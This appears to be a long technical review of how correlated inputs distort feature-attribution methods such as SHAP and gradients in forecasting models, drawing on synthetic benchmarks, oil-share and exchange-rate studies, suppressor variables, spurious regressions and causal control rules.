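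In the earlier example with two identical inputs, retraining likewise changed how the weight was divided but not the total. Caraker and colleagues describe a related property of SHAP. If a group of m inputs has a fixed total credit and each member's attribution has the same variance, the variance of the difference between two members' attributions is m/(m − 1) times what it would be if they varied independently. For a pair, this variance doubles because one input gains whatever credit the other loses.

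Block attributions came either from KernelSHAP treating each block as one input, with all its cells switched on or off together, or from adding up the attributions of single cells. The two methods matched the true attributions almost equally well. Krell and colleagues take this as further evidence that SHAP had described the single cells accurately, since inaccurate values would not have added up to the right totals.

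The function they used makes that result less surprising. In a sum of separate terms, a block's contribution always equals the sum of its cells' contributions. This need not be true when inputs interact. For example, if f = x1x2x3, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so x1 and x2 together get 0.67. If x1 and x2 form a single block, there are only two inputs, and the block gets 0.50. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and others found that different groupings could lead to opposite descriptions of what the model relied on.

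A smaller test supports grouping correlated inputs when the aim is only to rank the groups. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) uses three blocks of correlated inputs, with a strong, a medium and a weak effect on the target. SHAP spread credit among the inputs in each block, but averaging within blocks recovered the correct order. For the oil-share forecaster, this suggests that the combined credit of crude oil and the energy-share index is more trustworthy than the split between them, although a trader can't use the total to determine which of the two matters.

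### When correlation is uneven

The sea-temperature test was easier for attribution methods than a market might be, because it used a function without interactions. In the design that Krell and colleagues took from the earlier benchmark, neighbouring cells can also have similar effects on the target, so a network that moves credit from one cell to the next may still be nearly right. An energy-share index with no effect of its own would be a harder case. Each level of correlation also had its own randomly generated function, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of correlation from that of the function.

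More importantly, the experiment raised all the correlations together, which preserved their original pattern. Krell and colleagues suspect that this helped good networks find the right relationships. Correlations between market inputs are much less regular. For example, crude oil and the dollar may be only modestly correlated with each other while a third series is strongly correlated with both.

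Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, show how badly correlated inputs can distort measures of feature importance. Their target is x1 + x2 plus random noise, and three other inputs have no effect. They drew 1,000 data points, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and measured how much each input contributed to the trees' splits. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three correlation patterns.

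| Correlation pattern | Correlation of x1 or x2 with the target | Correlation of each irrelevant input with the target | Highest average importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 0.58 | 0 | x1 and x2 |
| 0.8 between every pair | 0.84 | 0.75 | x1 and x2 |
| 0.5 between x1 and x2, 0.8 between all other pairs | 0.75 | 0.80 | The irrelevant inputs |

The two middle columns follow from the formula for the target. In the last pattern, an irrelevant input is a better single predictor than either true driver, because it is strongly correlated with both. Lowering one correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 was therefore enough to put the wrong inputs at the top.

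A random forest is especially likely to favour the irrelevant inputs because each split uses only one input. A linear model trained to convergence on enough data would find the right weights. But gradient descent from zero first changes each weight in proportion to its input's covariance with the target, so a linear forecaster stopped very early would also favour the irrelevant inputs. Neural networks may do so for the same reason. The resulting ranking would be stable and faithful to the model, but it would mislead an analyst about which inputs determine the target.

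Measuring an input's importance by removing it and retraining the model leads to a different error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) tested this method in simulations with 2,000 data points. At a correlation of 0.2, the method identified the one important input in a linear model. At 0.8, that input's measured importance shrank, as crude oil's did in the earlier two-input example.

### Tests with time series

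No published test appears to repeat the experiment of Krell and colleagues with a forecaster. Such a test would need several time series with controlled correlation and known contributions, networks trained repeatedly, and standard attribution methods. Tests from 2025 and 2026 include some of these elements.

Several papers use synthetic data with known answers but don't examine redundancy between inputs. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025) checks whether a forecaster recovers the correct source series, delays and signs, and varies the noise and the number of series. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants drivers in four series but draws them independently. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that generates series with informative stretches at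 known positions, but for classification instead of forecasting.

*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) doesn't test a forecaster, but its synthetic inputs are correlated like the past values of a simple autocorrelated series. The correlation between inputs j and k is ρ to the power |j − k|, so it fades with distance. With 2,000 inputs and 2,500 data points, the paper's own network-based methods became worse at picking out the relevant inputs as ρ rose from 0 to 0.5. The correlation between closing prices on neighbouring days is far above 0.5.

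*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) does test explanations of forecasts. It uses three formulas instead of trained networks. Each predicts the next value of a series from an earlier value x1 and a later value x2:

- f1 = βx2
- f2 = βx2 + γx1
- f3 = βx2 + γ(x2 − δx1), on data where x2 always equals δx1

The bracketed term in f3 is always zero on these data, so f3 makes the same forecasts as f1. According to the paper, x1 should get credit only under f2. The table shows the credit that six of the eight methods gave x1.

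| Method | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

None of the eight methods passed on all three formulas. ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series, made the clearest error by giving x1 a lot of credit under f1, which doesn't contain x1. The failures under f3 are more debatable, because f3 does use x1, and a method that describes the formula should report this. The paper's rule is that an input deserves no credit if it adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. But when x2 always equals δx1, x2 adds no information either once x1 is known, so the rule would leave the whole forecast unexplained.

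Two other studies used trained forecasters and correlated series, but measured what the networks had learned instead of testing attribution methods. *PRELUDE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated series in which certain sources led the target by a fixed delay, then added a common component to every series, much as a market-wide movement affects most shares. It measured how much of the accuracy available from the true source each network achieved.

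When the common component's share was a quarter or more, removing it raised this figure two- to fourfold. When there was no common component, the same procedure made no difference. The common component also slowed learning. When its share was one half, a network had learned less than half of the source-specific information after 30 passes through the data. Networks have the same difficulty with two near-copies, whose sum they learn long before their difference. Any faithful attribution for such a network would give the true source too little credit.

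Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four pretrained forecasters on synthetic series where a common cause drove both an input and the target. Bai changed the input's future values and measured how much the forecast changed at the first step. In one experiment the input had no effect on the target, but the forecasts changed by 0.44 to 0.72 per unit of change in the input, compared with 0.42 for a regression that left out the common cause. When Bai generated the input independently of the common cause, the forecasts changed by 0.00.

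These responses are not attributions, but a gradient measures nearly the same thing, so a faithful gradient would also credit the ineffective input. Supplying the future values of the common cause should have solved the problem, as it did for least-squares regression, but it removed only about two thirds of the false response in Chronos-2, a third in TiRex-2 and almost none in TabPFN-TS.

The additional series also weakened a correct response in TiRex-2. On data where the input was independent of the common cause and had a true effect of 1, the model's response fell from 0.97 to 0.63 once it received the other series' future values. Bai attributes this to the stronger series crowding out the input. Adding an informative variable can therefore make a forecaster understate a true effect, even when the two inputs are uncorrelated.

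## Tests on market data: oil shares, exchange rates and gold

Market data have no known correct attribution, but they can show whether added inputs improve forecasts and whether explanations stay the same when the model is retrained. In a paper first posted in January 2022, Firouzjaee and Khalilian concluded that adding series correlated with oil shares does not make LSTMs more interpretable. However, their experiment measured only forecast errors, and those errors look doubtful.

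### Four oil companies and three added series

The paper gives results for four LSTMs for each company. One received only the company's own daily prices, and the other three also received crude oil, the dollar or gold. The networks trained on data from August 2009 to July 2020 and then forecast the following year. All had the same small design, with 14,729 weights.

| Company | Error measure | Own prices | With crude oil | With the dollar | With gold |
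|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Mean squared | 0.0037 | 0.026 | 0.135 | 0.023 |
| BP | Percentage | 8.34% | 8.32% | 8.10% | 8.31% |
| Cairn Energy | Mean squared | 78.6 | 146.4 | 79.4 | 48.4 |
| Cairn Energy | Percentage | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42.7% | 47.3% |
| Schlumberger | Mean squared | 0.0010 | 0.0096 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Schlumberger | Percentage | 2.57% | 2.83% | 2.52% | 2.57% |
| Total | Mean squared | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |
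| Total | Percentage | 2.58% | 2.62% | 2.61% | 2.58% |

(The percentages assume that a printed value of 0.083 means 8.3 percent.)

Mean squared error rose in 11 of the 12 cases with an added series, all except gold for Cairn, and the authors concluded that correlated inputs had not improved performance. But the percentage error fell in seven of the 12 cases, rose in four and stayed the same in one. For Cairn, the four networks rank in opposite order on the two measures.

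The paper's other figures suggest a reason. In 15 of the 16 networks, the root mean squared error is about 15.8 times the mean absolute error. For normally distributed errors, that ratio is about 1.25. With 250 test days, the ratio can be at most √250, or about 15.8, and a network could reach it only if its forecasts were exactly right on all but one day.

A mistake in the calculation is much more likely. If the software added up the daily errors e with their signs, so that overestimates cancelled underestimates, it would have computed (Σe)²/n as the mean squared error and |Σe|/n as the mean absolute error. The ratio of the root mean squared error to the mean absolute error would then always be √n. If so, the "mean squared errors" measure how far a network's forecasts were too high or too low on average, which is a poor guide to their accuracy. This would also explain how Total's root mean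 squared error could be 0.0005 when its percentage error was 2.6 percent and its share price was in the tens of euros.

The percentage errors may be more reliable, but they are large. BP's shares rarely move by 8 percent in a day, so a forecast of no change would probably have been more accurate than all four BP networks.

Even accurate error figures would not support the conclusion about interpretability. The paper computes no attributions, so it does not test whether the networks are explainable in any of the four senses. Accuracy is a poor substitute for attributions, because equally accurate networks can divide credit among their inputs quite differently. The paper also notes that an LSTM's internal states and weights are hard to interpret, but this applies equally to the networks without added series.

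The experiment hardly varied redundancy either, because each company's four daily prices were already nearly identical. For BP, adding Total's shares would have been a better test than adding crude oil, which was much less correlated with BP. With only one reported result for each combination, readers cannot separate the effect of an added series from that of random initialization.

### Correlations that disappear in shorter windows

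The most instructive part of the paper is its comparison of correlations over the whole period with those inside 40-day windows. The two differ much more for gold than for oil.

| Company | Gold, whole period | Gold, average window | Oil, whole period | Oil, average window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | −0.46 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Total | −0.55 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Schlumberger | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
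| Cairn Energy | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Part of the difference may come from the dates, since the whole period starts in 2009 and the windows start in 2013. But the negative correlation with gold disappears for all four companies, while the positive correlation with oil shrinks but remains positive. For BP and gold, the standard deviation across windows is 0.56, so the average over about 50 windows has a standard error of roughly 0.08 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The averages for oil are between 2.6 and 4.2 standard errors above zero.

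BP and gold were positively correlated in 26 of the 49 windows that the paper counts. A network trained on price levels could still use gold, because a high or low gold price helps to identify which part of the decade a day belongs to. A faithful attribution would then give gold a large negative effect. An analyst who concluded that BP tends to fall in weeks when gold rises would be wrong about half the time. (Series that trend can correlate strongly without any connection, as the next section explains.)

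### Studies that computed attributions

Other researchers have computed attributions for financial models. *Explaining Exchange Rate Forecasts with Macroeconomic Fundamentals Using Interpretive Machine Learning* (Neghab, Cevik and Wahab, 2023) forecasts the Canadian dollar's value in US dollars. It cites a 2021 study in which Jabeur and colleagues used SHAP to explain gold price forecasts.

Two papers from September 2026 explain neural networks. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, trained models to choose holdings in 346 large US companies. These models output portfolio weights instead of forecasts, but the same questions about attribution apply. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, forecast what would happen at the next trade in each of ten Nasdaq shares.

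| Subject | Data | Inputs | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | Daily and weekly, 2009–2021 | 10 economic and market series | Lasso (daily), boosted trees (weekly) |
| Gold price | Monthly, 1986–2019 | Economic series, commodity prices, exchange rates | Tree-based model |
| Share portfolios | Daily, 2000–2024 | 18 trading signals | Boosted trees and a feed-forward network |
| Individual trades | June 2024 | 20 past returns and 20 past trade volumes | Feed-forward network |

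The first two studies provide little evidence about neural networks. Neghab and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM), but over the full period it forecast worse than all five other models. They explained only the best model at each frequency. The gold study also compared a neural network with other models, but it explained a tree-based model.

### How much the inputs overlapped

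The exchange-rate study and the two from 2026 report attributions but not the correlations between inputs, so readers have to judge from the definitions how much the inputs overlap. The exchange-rate models used both the S&P 500 and the main Toronto share index, as well as two short-term interest-rate measures. Neghab and colleagues list correlation among inputs as one of five problems that exchange-rate models must address, but their rankings don't show how it affected the credit each input received.

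In the portfolio study, some inputs are formulas of others. One is a standardised trading signal,

(X − μ) / (σ / √(2κ)),

where X is a share's recent cumulative return after removing the influence of market-wide factors, μ is the level to which X tends to return, κ is the speed of that return, and σ is the volatility. X, μ, σ and κ are all separate inputs as well. When SHAP replaces one of the five without recalculating the others, it creates the kind of impossible combination that Kumar and colleagues warned about.

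Liang and colleagues cite the warning by Aas, Jullum and Løland that such methods can mislead when inputs are correlated. In response, they compare their attributions for the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) with Shapley values estimated directly for that ratio. The two sets of values have a correlation of about 0.76 for the trees and 0.90 for the network. This supports their approximation but doesn't resolve the problem of correlated inputs, because the direct estimates also set some inputs to their average while leaving related inputs unchanged.

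For individual trades, the correlated inputs are past values of the same series. Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, so the volumes of neighbouring trades are correlated. Naviglio and Lillo's main result is that the latest trade received by far the most credit. This correlation is less likely to distort that result than a ranking of the 12th and 13th trades back.

### Whether the rankings held up

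Neghab and colleagues name crude oil as the most important input, followed by gold and the Toronto index. Their detailed results are less consistent. They ranked the inputs by importance in the training data and by average SHAP value in the test data:

- **Daily, training data:** the leading inputs were crude oil, the S&P 500, the Toronto index and gold.
- **Daily, test data:** the top three were producer prices, crude oil and a US dollar interest rate.
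- **Weekly, training data:** the same four inputs led as in the daily training data, but oil was second and the S&P 500 fourth.
- **Weekly, test data:** the top three were the Toronto index, crude oil and gold.

Only oil appears near the top of every list. The paper attributes the change in order between the two share indices to a short-run effect of the US market and a long-run effect of the Canadian one. But the model also changed, from a lasso, whose choices between correlated inputs are unstable, to boosted trees. Repeatedly fitting the same model to resampled data would have shown whether the order of the indices was meaningful.

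The portfolio study allows a more direct comparison, because the trees and the network used the same 18 inputs and performed about equally well, with Sharpe ratios of 0.62 and 0.58 after trading costs. The correlation between their yearly attributions for portfolio weights averaged only 0.13, and the sign of an input's contribution matched 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. The trees relied mainly on the standardised signal and μ, while the network also relied heavily on trading volume and recent volatility. This looks like a Rashomon set in real market data, although differences between trees and networks probably account for part of the disagreement.

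Liang and colleagues' main test of persistence compares a fitted model's attributions in its validation year with the same model's attributions in the following year. They refitted both models every year, but this test doesn't compare one fit with another, so it doesn't measure stability under retraining. The network's median correlation between the two years was 0.99 for attributions of trading activity and 0.07 for attributions of the Sharpe ratio before costs. The inputs that drove the network's trading therefore stayed much the same, but the inputs that had earned money in one year were a poor guide to which would do so in the next.

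Naviglio and Lillo trained a separate network for each share and found similar patterns in all ten. Recent purchases raised the forecast return, and the effect levelled off for large trades. This is better evidence than a single network, but it doesn't show how much the attributions for one share would change if its network were retrained from a different random start. They also compared the network's average forecasts with averages computed directly from the data, and the two mostly agreed. This supports the overall pattern, but it can't confirm how SHAP divided the credit between past returns and past volumes, because the averages contain no such division.

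### Putting explanations to use

Both 2026 papers also acted on their explanations. Liang and colleagues strengthened inputs that had contributed positively to the Sharpe ratio after costs and weakened those that had contributed negatively, without retraining the models. The ratio rose for all eight combinations of model and adjustment rule, and seven of the increases were statistically significant. The network had the largest increase, from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly because its daily trading fell from 26.7 to 13.0 percent of the portfolio.

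This is good evidence that the attributions contained useful information about the models. But it can't show that the favoured inputs drove share prices, because the intervention changed only a model's inputs, not the market.

Naviglio and Lillo used the attributions to design a formula with only two inputs, the latest return r and the latest signed volume v (positive for a purchase and negative for a sale):

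next return = α + A tanh(βv) + sign(v) × [C − D tanh(λ|r|)].

The first term after the constant α is the levelling-off effect of volume. The last term strengthens that effect if the latest trade left the price unchanged, and weakens or reverses it after a large price move. On held-out data, the formula forecast returns better than the 40-input network for seven of the ten shares. On average, it explained 8.5 percent of the variance, compared with 7.1 percent for the network and 5.0 percent for a linear model with 40 inputs.

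So the explanation led to a simpler and better forecaster, which few other attribution studies have achieved. But it is still uncertain how to divide the credit within the formula. If β is large, tanh(βv) is nearly sign(v), and the data determine A + C much better than A or C separately. The paper associates A with volume and C with the return, but moving some of the effect from one to the other would hardly change the forecasts.

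### From attributions to causes

The causal claims in these papers often go beyond the attributions. Neghab and colleagues call crude oil "the leading factor that determines the exchange rate dynamics". They also use events to explain individual SHAP values. They link oil's negative contribution to a forecast in January 2011 to the threat that the US shale boom posed to Canadian exports, and its positive contribution in February to the benefit of higher oil prices to Canada. Since a plausible story is available for either sign, these stories are weak evidence that the SHAP values are right.

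The paper's example from 2017 shows a more specific problem. Oil's daily SHAP values were negative in July, moved toward zero until mid-September and then became positive. The paper relates this to a recovery in Canada's oil industry and to earlier research on changes in the sign of the relation between oil and the currency. But the model was a lasso, which is linear, so an input's marginal Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average. With a fixed weight, oil's value changes sign when the oil price crosses its average. The plot can therefore look like this even if the relation between oil and the currency never changes.

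Naviglio and Lillo warn that SHAP values describe the model and are not causal effects. But they also suggest that their approach can help distinguish "genuine market mechanisms" from spurious patterns. The agreement with averages from the data can't establish that, because a spurious correlation would appear in both. Liang and colleagues likewise describe comparing their two models as a test of whether the models identify similar "economic drivers", although both learned from the same historical correlations.

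### Do added inputs reduce the error?

How much an added input helps depends heavily on which inputs the model already has. Neghab and colleagues started with models that used only calendar inputs, such as the day of the week, and whose typical error was about 6 percent of the exchange rate. Adding crude oil lowered the error to about 4 percent in the best cases. Adding gold and then the Toronto index made little further difference over the full period, although the researchers rank these two just behind oil. Redundancy among the inputs could explain this, and gold might have helped more if they had added it before oil.

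The benefits also changed over time. Oil made almost no difference in 2019–2021. In 2014–2016, gold made the forecasts worse, while the Toronto index improved them.

None of these models received past values of the exchange rate. Adding five past values to the full set of inputs cut the lasso's one-day error by 85 percent, from 2.8 to about 0.4 percent of the rate, but cut the recurrent network's error by only 19 percent. Oil and the other inputs had evidently been serving as proxies for the current level of the exchange rate, and their published attributions reflected this. A trader who can see today's rate would find it more useful to know how much oil improves a forecast that already includes that rate.

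Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, as the results for Chronos-2 and the S&P 500 in the first section showed. In the trade data, Naviglio and Lillo found that longer histories did not systematically improve forecasts once a network had the most recent trades. These results give little reason to expect that adding another correlated series would much improve one-day forecasts that already use today's price.

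Timing errors can easily distort such comparisons. Naviglio and Lillo found that the unexpected part of the trade happening at the same moment explained, on average, 16 percent of the remaining variation in returns for one group of shares and 18 percent for the other. This was more than twice what the network explained from the whole past. A forecaster doesn't have this information in advance. If a data supplier records an input slightly too late, or a researcher carelessly aligns two markets' closing times, a useless input may appear to improve the forecasts considerably.

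### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment could use the same oil companies but forecast daily percentage changes, which avoids most of the trouble with trending prices. Every network would receive the company's own past changes and those of the dollar. The researchers would then compare five sets of inputs:

1. no further inputs
2. crude oil
3. crude oil and the energy-share index
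4. crude oil and a noisy copy of it, with a correlation of 0.95
5. crude oil and a placebo, made by moving the energy index's history to the wrong years

The placebo has the same internal patterns as the real index but no reliable relation to oil or the company. Comparing the third set with the fifth therefore separates the effect of a correlated input from the effect of having one more input. The fourth set shows what happens when the added input contains no new information.

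For each set, the researchers would train 100 networks that differ only in their random starts, and repeat this for ten successive test years. That makes 5,000 networks per company, which is feasible if the networks are as small as Firouzjaee and Khalilian's. With 100 networks, the share in which oil ranks above the dollar has a standard error of at most five percentage points.

The ten test years are necessary because improvements in daily forecasts are hard to detect. If an added input truly explains an extra fraction δ of the variance in daily changes, and the forecast errors are independent, the expected improvement in squared error over n test days is about ½√(nδ) times its standard error. With δ at 1 percent, this ratio is only 0.8 after one year of 250 days and takes 1,600 days, or more than six years, to reach 2. One-year tests like those on the oil shares could therefore miss a useful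 input or show an improvement that is due to luck.

Each meaning of "explainable" needs its own measurement. To test whether the attributions are faithful, the researchers could replace inputs with values from similar real days and compare the change in the forecast with the attributions. To test stability, they could count how often oil and the dollar swap ranks across the 100 networks and measure how much the combined attribution for oil and the energy index varies. To test ease of use, they could give analysts the explanations and ask them to predict how the forecast would change if oil fell by 5 percent.

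Part of the experiment would keep the real inputs but replace the company's share price with an artificial target, because checking whether an explanation is right about the world requires a known answer. The target could depend on oil and the dollar but not on the energy index, with enough noise that the inputs explain only about 5 percent of its variance. This would combine the irregular correlations of real markets with known contributions from each input.

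The researchers should decide before training which results would count as harm. If adding the energy index makes oil and the dollar swap ranks more often than adding the placebo does, correlation has made the explanation less stable. If the combined credit of oil and the index also stays steady, the instability comes from how the networks or the attribution method divide that credit.

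## How a correlated input comes to look like a cause

An attribution can be faithful to a network and stay the same after every retraining, yet still identify a spurious driver. Training gives weight to any input that improves the forecast, even if that input has no effect on the target. Most of the examples below use linear forecasters trained to convergence on plenty of data, so there is one best set of weights and the random initialization doesn't affect the result. All variables are measured as deviations from their averages, and separate influences are independent, with a variance of 1 unless otherwise stated.

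### Common causes

Suppose the oil company's share price follows demand for energy, Z, exactly, and the price of oil has no effect on the share price. The oil price is Z plus independent noise from supply disruptions, with the same variance as Z. If the oil price is the forecaster's only input, its best weight is 1/2. The forecast then explains half of the share price's variance, and a faithful attribution assigns all of the forecast to oil. But if a pipeline accident raises the oil price by 1 while demand stays the same, the forecast rises by 0.5 and the share price doesn't change.

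If the modeller adds demand itself as an input, demand gets a weight of 1 and oil's weight falls to 0, so adding a correlated input removes a false driver.

Nobody can observe demand that precisely, though. Suppose the modeller instead adds a survey of factory orders that equals Z plus its own noise, with the same variance as the noise in oil. Oil and the survey then each get a weight of 1/3 and together explain two thirds of the variance. A more precise survey reduces oil's weight, but the weight falls below 0.05 only if the variance of the survey's noise is less than 1/18 of the variance of demand. Adding more surveys of the original quality also reduces oil's weight slowly. It takes 18 of them to bring it down to 0.05, and oil still ranks equal with the surveys because each of them has the same weight.

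Real networks may do worse than this arithmetic suggests. In Bai's experiment, the pretrained forecasters still showed part of their false response even when the common cause was included as an input.

### Suppressors

An input can also appear important when it is unrelated to the target. Suppose a foreign share index quoted in dollars is the sum of local growth and an unrelated currency effect, and the forecaster has to predict local growth from the index and the currency effect. Subtracting the currency effect from the index gives local growth exactly, so the best weights are 1 for the index and −1 for the currency effect.

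On a day when G is 1 and C is 2, the index is up by 3. The marginal Shapley values are 3 for the index and −2 for the currency, so an analyst could easily conclude that a strong currency holds back growth. The conditional values, 1.25 and −0.25, give a weaker version of the same false impression. Removing the currency and retraining seems to confirm its importance, because the explained variance drops from 100 to 50 percent. The index isn't a driver either, since it reflects local growth rather than causing it.

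Statisticians call an input like the currency a suppressor. A suppressor improves the forecast by removing irrelevant variation from another input. The dollar in the first section's four-day table was also a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model still uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

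*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular attribution methods perform poorly on a benchmark with known answers when suppressors are present. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues then worked out why in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), using a classification problem with two inputs. The first is a signal of +1 or −1 plus noise, and the second is pure noise that correlates with the noise in the first. The best classifier is linear and subtracts part of the second input from the first.

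The table gives results for one of the paper's settings, where the two noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The numbers follow from the paper's formulas.

| Method | Informative input | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Rise in error when the input's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Marginal and conditional Shapley values | credit | credit |
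| Integrated gradients | credit | credit |
| LIME | credit | credit |
| Counterfactual (smallest change that flips the decision) | changes | changes |
| Pattern | credit | 0 |
| FIRM | credit | 0 |

Pattern is the covariance between an input and the model's output. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with one input when the others take the values that usually accompany it. Both assign the suppressor zero importance because they measure each input's relation to the output separately, and the suppressor by itself is unrelated to the output.

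Pattern removes the suppressor but brings back the false driver that the common cause had created. In the example with demand and oil, the forecaster with both inputs doesn't use oil and outputs Z, yet oil's covariance with this output is 1, the same as demand's. Wilming and colleagues require only that an important input have some statistical association with the target, and oil meets that condition. Haufe and colleagues accept that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss, which include finding targets for intervention.

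Wilming and colleagues also warn that looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't help, since a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. That ratio depends partly on the units of the inputs. Once both inputs are standardised, the suppressor's weight in their problem is always smaller than the informative input's. In the setting above it is 0.53 times as large, which is still far from zero.

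Haufe and colleagues add that common faithfulness tests can't expose suppressors. These tests remove an input and check whether the predictions get worse, which they do when the input is a suppressor. The result correctly shows that the model needs the input, but reading it as information about the target is a mistake.

### Intermediate steps

Correlated inputs can hide a real driver as well as create a false one. Suppose a rise of 1 in the dollar lowers the price of oil by 0.5, a rise of 1 in oil raises the share by 0.8, and the dollar affects the share in no other way. A forecaster with only the dollar as input gives it a weight of −0.4, which is its true effect. When the modeller adds oil, oil gets a weight of 0.8 and the dollar gets 0. The dollar still affects the share as much as before, but its weight is 0 because the oil price already reflects that effect.

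Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, found that a consequence of the target can rank above one of its causes when a neural network's inputs are scored by importance. He generated 10,000 data points for nine variables with known causal relations and trained a network to predict one from the other eight. One input had a correlation of 0.92 with the target and a strong effect on it, but only through another input. When all eight inputs were present, this indirect cause had little importance as measured by Shapley values. The inputs ranked highest were the intermediate one, another direct cause, and a consequence of the target.

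Removing the consequence made little difference to the credit given to the hidden cause. When Vowels also removed the intermediate step, the cause got substantial credit. It was again among the most important inputs after he removed another variable that depended on that step. Linear regression behaved the same way. A random forest trained on the same data was much harder to interpret, and with all eight inputs it gave nearly all the credit to the consequence.

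For exploring data, Vowels recommends measuring each input's association with the target separately, or using methods that search for causal relations. The first option would restore the dollar's credit, but it would also restore oil's in the example where demand drives both oil and the share, so it can't distinguish a cause from an input that is only correlated with the target.

### Shared trends

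Two unrelated series can also appear related. This happens easily with random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random change. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, note that random walks describe certain prices well, particularly in speculative markets.

One experiment generated unrelated random walks of 50 values each and used linear regression to explain one of them from between one and five others. It then applied the standard test for a relation, which should give a false alarm in about 5 percent of cases. The procedure was repeated 100 times for each number of inputs.

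| Unrelated inputs | False alarms, levels | Average R², levels | False alarms, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

(The R² values include a correction for the number of inputs.)

A series that wanders slowly can stay above or below its average for a long time, so 50 of its values contain much less information than 50 independent observations. Two such series often drift together or apart by chance. The false alarms almost disappear in the last column because day-to-day changes in a random walk are independent.

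Granger and Newbold also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending for 1947 to 1962. The corrected R² was 0.99 when the regression used levels but −0.03 when it used changes, meaning that the inputs then explained nothing.

A linear network trained to convergence on squared error ends up with the same weights as a linear regression, so these results apply to it directly. There seems to be no comparable simulation with nonlinear networks, but they are more flexible and could probably fit chance patterns at least as closely. Retraining from different random initial weights would not reveal the problem, because the unrelated series does fit the training years. Retraining on another decade might reveal it, just as the negative correlation between BP and gold vanished in shorter windows.

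A close match between forecasts and prices does not show that a network has found drivers, either. Sitaula and Opitz trained 12 LSTM designs on S&P 500 levels, each from 30 random starts. Every design's forecasts had an average correlation above 0.996 with actual prices. Yet none of the designs, and none of their linear models, had a lower average error than the no-change forecast. When prices wander, any forecast close to the latest price correlates this highly with actual prices, whatever the other inputs contribute. Sitaula and Opitz did not compute attributions, but their result suggests that a high correlation between forecasts and prices is no reason to trust an attribution.

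Modellers can reduce the problem by using changes instead of levels. Granger and Newbold recommended building models with both and comparing them, but warned that no rule works for every group of series. Converting only the target to changes may not be enough. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin report in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics* that regressions can find spurious predictors even of share returns, which are not strongly correlated from one period to the next. Searching through many candidate inputs makes this worse, because slowly wandering series are more likely to be selected. Their simulations suggest that many published regressions with a single predictor may be spurious.

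### Good and bad controls

Adding a correlated input can remove a false driver or create one, depending on how the input is causally related to the other variables. In statistics, a control is a variable that an analyst adds to a regression to estimate another variable's effect. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to determine when a control brings the estimate closer to the true effect. The examples in the table apply their rules to the oil company's share.

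| Place of the added input | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause of oil and the share | Demand for energy | Good |
| Intermediate step between the dollar and the share | Oil | Bad for the dollar's total effect |
| Cause of the share only | News about the company | Neutral, and usually makes the estimate more precise |
| Cause of oil only | Supply disruptions | Neutral, but bad if a hidden common cause remains |
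| Common effect of two influences, one of them on the target | Index that combines local growth and currency | Bad |

Supply disruptions are the most surprising entry because adding them as an input increases oil's false credit. In the first example, oil was the sum of demand and a supply disturbance, the share followed demand alone, and oil by itself had a weight of 1/2. If the modeller adds an exact measure of the supply disturbance, the forecaster can subtract it from oil and recover demand. Oil's weight then doubles to 1, and supply gets a weight of −1. Cinelli and colleagues call this increase bias amplification, and the supply measure is a suppressor in the sense of Haufe and colleagues.

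Adding demand instead of supply also makes the forecast perfect, but gives oil a weight of 0. So two forecasters can predict the share equally well even though one gives oil a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. Their errors don't show which is right about the world.

An index that combines local growth and the currency is a common effect of the two, which Cinelli and colleagues call a collider. Growth and the currency are unrelated in the data as a whole, but they become related once we know the index, because a high index with a weak currency must mean strong growth. Adding the index therefore changes the currency's weight from 0 to −1.

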